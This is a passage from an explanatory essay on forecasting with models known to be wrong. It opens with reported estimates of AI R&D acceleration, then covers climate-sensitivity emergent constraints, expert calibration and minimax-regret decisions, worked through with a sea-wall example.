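The assumption that AI would speed up its own development has also gained support. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3, and guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. On a combined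 index of benchmarks, progress was 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic but 1.4 times as fast across all developers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges the acceleration several months ahead of AI 2027's schedule (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI).

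The dispute over the growth curve remains unsettled. Starting from a horizon of 15 minutes in February 2025, a constant doubling time of 3.9 months gives 3.0 hours in April 2026, and AI 2027's superexponential curve, without the research speed-up, gives 2.9 hours. Both match the outcome, but by February 2028 the first gives about 150 hours and the second about 10,000. METR may also find it hard to tell which curve is right. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

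titotal's criticisms of the model's structure were about whether the evidence justified the curve and whether the code did what the text implied. Fast progress since then doesn't answer them, just as slow progress wouldn't have proved them right. If a company builds a superhuman coder in 2027, the version of the model with the bugs will have had a more accurate median than the corrected one, but Lifland was still right to fix them.

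## Learning and deciding from models known to be wrong

The AI 2027 timelines model was a poor source of a precise date, but critics used it to find out which assumptions affected the date. Judging the whole model as right or wrong would overlook that use. A forecaster can learn from a wrong model in several ways, each suited to particular questions.

### Judging a model for a purpose

In *Model Evaluation* (2020), Parker argues that modellers should test whether a model is adequate for a stated purpose rather than whether it is true. A model is adequate for a purpose, in a given type of use, if people who use it in that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. So the evaluator has to specify what counts as success, who will use the model, how, and under what conditions.

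Suppose forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center want to predict whether the sea at certain places will rise above a dangerous level in the next 48 hours. A model is adequate for this if they are very likely to be right when they use it with their usual method, in a climate like today's. The same model might be inadequate for forecasters who estimate the starting conditions differently, if one of its simplifications amplifies their errors. Researchers who compared water policies for the Rhine delta up to 2100 needed only rough figures for floods and droughts, but they had to try many policies within a five-year programme, so a slower, more accurate model could have been less useful to them.

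A model can score well overall and still fail at the task it is needed for. According to Parker, the CMIP6 models that warm the most did well on the usual broad comparisons with past climate, and scientists considered them an improvement on earlier models. But many of them did badly on a more specific test, reproducing the warming from 1981 to 2017, when greenhouse gases increased a lot and other influences changed little. Even a test chosen for the purpose can be misleading, though, because natural variability held down warming during much of that period.

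The philosopher Joel Katzav objects that it is usually unclear which observations could show that a climate model is adequate for its purpose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this depends on the case, since physicists have no trouble establishing what the ideal gas law is good for. Katzav's objection is strongest for long-range forecasts, because nobody can yet check how often they succeed. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, adds that judging by purpose can fail when different people produce and use the data. CMIP may have this problem, because many people use its archive for purposes the modellers never considered.

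### Tracing a disagreement to its source

Researchers can use differences between models to decide what to measure. They split each model's output into the contributions of separate processes, find the process whose contribution differs most between models, and then observe that process in the real world.

In a simple account of climate sensitivity,

sensitivity = F / (h − c)

where F is the extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide, about 3.7 watts per square metre. For each degree of warming, the Earth loses h more watts to space, and changes in clouds add c watts back. Suppose h is 1.7 in every model but c ranges from 0 to 0.9. Their sensitivities then range from 2.2 to 4.6 degrees, and all of the disagreement is about clouds. If measurements showed that c was between 0.3 and 0.6, the range would shrink to between 2.6 and 3.4 degrees.

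*Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5* (Schlund, Lauer and colleagues, 2020) explains that clouds are also the main source of disagreement among real models. Low clouds cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, and models differ in how much of this reflection is lost as the world warms. Researchers cannot observe the clouds of 2100, but they can compare each model with satellite records of how the reflectivity of low clouds changes when the sea below them warms or cools from one year to the next. They have to assume that clouds respond to a century of warming much as they do to a warm year.

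The source of disagreement can also change from one generation of models to the next. CMIP5 models differed mostly in their clouds over the subtropical oceans. In CMIP6, much of the disagreement among the more sensitive models was about clouds over the Southern Ocean, and the range of sensitivities grew from 2.1–4.7 to 1.8–5.6 degrees. One likely reason is that some newer models have more liquid water and less ice in their cold clouds. Warming turns cloud ice into droplets, which reflect more sunlight and limit the warming, but this effect is weaker in clouds that have less ice to convert.

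This method can't find an error that all the models share. In the example, suppose the true value of h is 1.4 instead of 1.7. A model with the correct c of 0.45 would give a sensitivity of 3.0 degrees when the true sensitivity is 3.9, and the differences between the models would not reveal the error in h.

### Emergent constraints

Researchers can also look for something observable today that goes along with the future quantity across models. They call such a relation, combined with an observation, an emergent constraint. Several of the estimates of future warming in earlier sections came from this method, which has four steps:

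1. For each of M models, calculate the observable quantity x and the future quantity y.
2. Fit a straight line, y = a + bx, through the M points.
3. Put the observed value of x into the equation to get an estimate of y.
4. Calculate the uncertainty from the scatter around the line and the error in the observation.

If s is the typical distance of the models from the line, the variance of the estimate before allowing for observational error is

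s² × [1 + 1/M + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xₘ − x̄)²]

where x̄ is the models' average x. The second and third terms in the brackets allow for uncertainty about the line's height and slope. The 1 treats the real climate as one more point scattered around the line, just as the exchangeable reading treats the truth as one more model. An error of σ in the observation adds roughly b²σ². For example, suppose 20 models give the line y = 1 + 2x with s = 0.4, and the observed x is 0.9 ± 0.1, which is also the models' average. The estimate of y is then 2.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.46.

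In 2018 Peter Cox and colleagues estimated climate sensitivity from year-to-year fluctuations in global temperature. Their measure, x, combined the size of the fluctuations with how closely each year resembles the one before. They had a theoretical reason to expect x to be related to sensitivity, because a system's response to random disturbances is linked to its response to a steady push. Using the CMIP5 models and the observed record, they estimated a sensitivity of 2.8 degrees, with a 66 percent range of 2.2 to 3.4. The IPCC's range at the time was 1.5 to 4.5.

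Schlund and colleagues repeated the calculation with more of the CMIP5 models and then with CMIP6.

| | CMIP5 | CMIP6 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated sensitivity (66 percent range) | 3.03 ± 0.73 °C | 3.71 ± 1.09 °C |
| Share of the variation among models that the line explains | 31% | 1% |
| Chance of a relation this strong if none exists | 0.3% | 54% |

A line that explains 1 percent of the variation is almost flat, so it gives nearly the same sensitivity whatever the observation. The CMIP6 estimate is therefore little more than the average of the CMIP6 models. *Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints* (Williamson, Cox and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the original researchers, examines why the method worked for CMIP5 and not for CMIP6. Other researchers had already found that the assumed straight-line relation fails when a simple model includes a deep ocean.

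Schlund and colleagues tested ten other constraints in the same way. Ten of the 11 constraints explained less of the variation in CMIP6 than in CMIP5, and the estimated ranges were 51 percent wider on average. Eight passed a 5 percent significance test in CMIP5, but only five did in CMIP6. Five of 11 is still far more than the one in 20 expected by chance, so some of the constraints probably contain real information. The one constraint that explained more in CMIP6 uses the seasonal response of low clouds to sea temperature, and it shows how much the result can depend on the choice of models. It explained 38 percent of the variation among the CMIP5 models in the original study, 5 percent when Schlund and colleagues added 11 more CMIP5 models, and 62 percent in CMIP6.

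Some constraints are probably flukes. Researchers have a few dozen models and thousands of quantities to choose from, and if they test 200 quantities unrelated to climate sensitivity, about ten will pass a 5 percent significance test. A physical explanation is some protection against this. In 2018 Peter Caldwell and colleagues examined 19 published constraints on climate sensitivity and judged only four credible. The rest were implausible or couldn't be tested by their method.

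### How a shared error can create the relation

Suppose one cloud parameter, k, determines both an observable quantity, x, and the climate sensitivity in degrees, y, in every model, with x = k and y = 1 + 2k. The models then lie exactly on the line y = 1 + 2x. In the real climate k is 0.9, but a process that no model contains adds 0.2 to x and 0.8 to y. The real sensitivity is therefore 1 + 1.8 + 0.8 = 3.6 degrees. Researchers observe x = 1.1, and the line gives them 3.2 degrees. Because the models fit the line perfectly, the only uncertainty the researchers report is the error in their observation.

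If some of the models had contained the missing process, their points would have scattered around the line and the estimate would have been less certain. Schlund and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the weaker relations in CMIP6, whose more complex models probably include more of the relevant processes. If so, the relations in older models were tight partly because those models left such processes out.

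Shared code can have a similar effect. Suppose 20 models come from two families, and the members of each family are nearly identical. A graph of any two quantities on which the families differ will show two tight clusters, and a straight line can always be drawn through two clusters. A significance test that treats the 20 models as independent would rate the relation as highly significant, although there are effectively only two data points.

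Schlund and colleagues recommend treating a constraint based on clouds as evidence about the cloud process involved rather than about climate sensitivity as a whole. Lutsko (2020), in *Do Cloud-Based Emergent Constraints on Climate Sensitivity Fail in CMIP6?*, favours calculating the relation separately for different regions, such as the subtropical North Pacific and the Southern Ocean, and checking whether they give similar sensitivities. This could expose a fluke, but not an error that affects every region alike.

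### Reading models as possibilities

A more cautious approach is to treat each model's answer as something that might happen, without attaching a probability. In 2007 David Stainforth and colleagues called the range of such answers a "non-discountable envelope". On this reading, the five models in the sea-wall example give the planner a reason not to dismiss 3.8 degrees of warming. They don't make 3.0 degrees more likely than 3.8 or rule out 4.5. The envelope is a minimum estimate of the uncertainty, and new models may widen it.

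An outcome that nobody can rule out may still be impossible. The groups that built the exponential population models couldn't rule out their figure of 22,026, because they didn't know the limit was 1,000. The philosopher Gregor Betz has examined the rule that a scenario counts as possible until someone shows it conflicts with what is known. This rule allows a planner to consider 4.5 degrees even though no model produced it. But it excludes very little when scientists know little, and a planner can't prepare for everything.

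Parker reports two other complaints, that stating possibilities without probabilities gives decision-makers limited help and that it understates what scientists know. The second complaint is clearly right about global temperature but is weaker for rainfall in one county.

Possibilities are more useful when someone works out what they would mean for a particular place. In the "storyline" approach, climate scientists pick one possible future, often an unlikely but very damaging one, and describe its consequences in detail. Wilco Hazeleger and colleagues proposed in 2015 to re-simulate storms that people remember in a warmer world. If the simulated storm drops 40 percent more rain, a town can work out which streets would flood and whether its drains would cope, without knowing how likely the storm is.

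### Building models to differ on purpose

The range of results from CMIP depends on the models that research groups happened to build. It might be wider if modellers deliberately pushed their models towards unusual behaviour.

The most common way to test how a model's results depend on its parameters is a perturbed-parameter ensemble, which runs the model with different combinations of parameter values. The number of combinations grows quickly as parameters are added. Ten parameters with three values each give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations, far more than modellers can run on a full climate model. They therefore run a small sample of the combinations or use a simpler model.

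Modellers have to replace a formula or remove a simplification to vary the equations too, as the builders of the high-resolution model ICON did. The most informative pair of models would fit the past equally well but give very different forecasts, like the earlier models with weak and strong cooling from aerosols. Researchers can infer from such a pair that better measurements of aerosols would be more useful than another model that fits the same temperature record.

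Modellers' priorities also affect which differences they explore. Parker notes that most climate modelling groups are in rich northern countries and often prioritise predicting their own region's climate. Julie Jebeile and Michel Crucifix propose that people with a wider range of values and viewpoints influence how modellers develop and evaluate climate models. Some climate scientists instead want to pool people and computers to build a few models with grid cells 1 to 10 kilometres wide. That could remove a simplification that nearly all current models share, but it would leave fewer separately built models to compare.

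Even a well-designed set varies only the assumptions that somebody thought of questioning.

### Judging what every model leaves out

Thompson and Smith use "model-land" for the imaginary world in which a model is perfect. A probability calculated there applies to the real world only if the model is adequate for the question. Thompson and Smith argue that the chance that it is adequate has to come from outside the models, and that differences among the models may give no information about it. A forecaster has to ask experts who understand the physics. If the experts think the models aren't adequate, Thompson and Smith want forecasters to say so and explain why.

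Let q be the probability that the models are adequate. The probability of an event is then

q × (probability if the models are adequate) + (1 − q) × (probability if they aren't)

Suppose the models give a 5 percent chance that warming will exceed 4 degrees. Experts think there is a 20 percent chance that the models leave out something important, and a 30 percent chance of exceeding 4 degrees if they do. The overall probability is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 percent, twice what the models give.

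The IPCC's usual method makes a cruder adjustment of this kind. Its scientists fit a bell curve to the latest models' projections and take the range that contains the middle 90 percent of the curve. They call that range only "likely", meaning that it has at least a 66 percent chance of containing the real outcome. This allows up to a 34 percent chance of an outcome outside the range, compared with 10 percent from the curve alone. In 2013, for example, the IPCC judged warming of 1.4 to 3.1 degrees by the end of the century "likely" under a moderately high emissions scenario. Parker notes that one could ask why the IPCC lowers its confidence by one category and not two. It would also make sense to lower it further for regional rainfall than for global temperature.

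### Checking the experts

Some of the checking can be done immediately, by asking the experts questions that the questioner can answer but they can't. Suppose an expert gives ranges for 20 quantities, each meant to have a 90 percent chance of containing the true value. About 18 should contain it. If only ten do, the expert is badly overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would get ten or fewer right only about seven times in a million. Smaller faults are harder to detect. An expert whose ranges contain the true value 80 percent of the time will get about 16 right, but a well-calibrated expert will get 16 or fewer right 13 percent of the time.

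Testing experts on questions with known answers shows whether they know the limits of their knowledge on those questions. An expert who does well on questions about last year's rainfall may still be a poor judge of what climate models leave out. Experts can also make the same errors as each other, as most forecasters of AI progress did.

New generations of models provide a more direct check. Experts could record which omissions worry them and how much they expect each one to change the forecast. When modellers later add a missing process, they can compare the actual change with the expected one. If the forecast hardly changes, that omission mattered little. Parker describes the same reasoning for whole generations of models. The large-scale patterns of temperature and rainfall change in CMIP5 were similar to those in CMIP3, which counts against the idea that the older models' cruder formulas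 had produced them. But this check covers only processes that modellers have since added or improved.

### Choosing without a best model

A decision-maker may trust neither the models' probabilities nor the experts'. The economist Charles Manski explains how to choose in that case in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026). Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Manski argues that someone who can't tell which of several hypotheses is true can act without accepting any of them.

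Economists call a quantity partially identified when data and credible assumptions narrow it to a range but not to a single value. Suppose a town asks every household whether its basement has flooded. Of the 80 percent who reply, half say yes. The true share is between 40 percent, if none of the other households flooded, and 60 percent, if all of them did. Surveying more towns with the same response rate wouldn't narrow that range. The town could get an exact answer, 50 percent, by assuming that the households that didn't reply flooded at the same rate as those that did, but flooded households may be more eager to reply. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less believable conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

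Manski and two colleagues applied the same idea to climate models in 2021. The available data can't identify one model as the best, so they proposed keeping every credible model and treating each as possibly correct. They then compared climate policies by their regret. The regret of an option under a given model is its cost minus the cost of the cheapest option under that model:

regret = cost of this option − lowest cost of any option

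The minimax-regret rule is to find each option's largest regret under any of the models, then choose the option for which this is smallest.

Suppose a town has to choose between a low and a high sea wall, and has three models of sea-level rise. The costs, in millions, include construction and flood damage.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the low wall | 2 | 4 | 12 | 6.0 | 12 |
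| Cost of the high wall | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6.3 | 7 |
| Regret of the low wall | 0 | 0 | 5 | | 5 |
| Regret of the high wall | 4 | 2 | 0 | | 4 |

The town builds the low wall if it gives the models equal weight and minimizes the average cost, but the high wall if it minimizes the greatest regret. The average costs are close, so a small change in the weights would also lead it to build the high wall. If A and B are equally likely, the high wall has the lower expected cost once the probability of C exceeds 37.5 percent, compared with 33 percent under equal weighting.

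Another cautious rule, maximin, selects the option with the least bad worst case. It also selects the high wall here, but it can disagree with minimax regret. If the low wall cost 10 under model C instead of 12, its greatest regret would be 3, so minimax regret would select the low wall. Maximin would still select the high wall, because its worst-case cost would be 7, compared with 10 for the low wall. Maximin ignores how much the town would save with a low wall if the sea rose only a little.

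Manski also shows that minimizing regret can favour a mixture. If each stretch of coast protects its own land, the town could build the high wall along 5/9 of the coast and the low wall along the rest. The town's greatest regret would then be 2.2, compared with 4 for the high wall alone. In most cases these rules can show only that a choice is reasonable, not that it is the best one.

### Which models are on the list

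Minimax regret has an advantage over equal weighting when some models are near-copies, because duplicating a model leaves every regret unchanged. A second copy of model C would raise the average cost of the low wall to 7.5 and the high wall to 6.5, so equal weighting would now favour the high wall, although the town had learned nothing.

But adding or removing a single model can change the decision. Without model C, the low wall is cheaper under every model, so the town has no reason to build the high one. Suppose instead that the town keeps C and adds a model D, in which the sea hardly rises, the low wall costs 0.5 and the high wall costs 6. The greatest regret of the high wall becomes 5.5, so minimax regret favours the low wall. The rule needs no probabilities, but whoever decides that C or D is credible enough to include has nearly as much influence as someone who assigns probabilities.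 Manski accepts that the list of models is subjective, and argues that it should come from plausible theory and the available data.

Adding an option that the town would reject can also change its choice. Suppose someone proposes building no wall, which costs 0 under model A, 9 under B and 30 under C. The town would reject this option, since its greatest regret is 23. But it is the cheapest option under model A, so adding it raises the high wall's regret there from 4 to 6. The low wall's greatest regret is still 5, so the town would now choose the low wall instead of the high one.

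An outcome that none of the models includes doesn't affect the choice. Manski acknowledges that this kind of decision theory deals only with "known unknowns", not with possibilities that nobody has thought of. If a process missing from all three models would flood the town behind either wall, the regrets in the table don't account for that flood.

The town may be able to avoid depending so heavily on the list. Suppose it can build a low wall on foundations strong enough to take a higher one later, at a total cost of 3, 5 or 8 under models A, B and C. The regret of this option is only 1 under each model, and its average cost of 5.3 is lower than that of either wall. It also gives the town time to see how fast the sea is rising. This works only if the town can still raise the wall when it needs to. Delay often removes options, for example if people build houses on the land that the wider wall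 would need.
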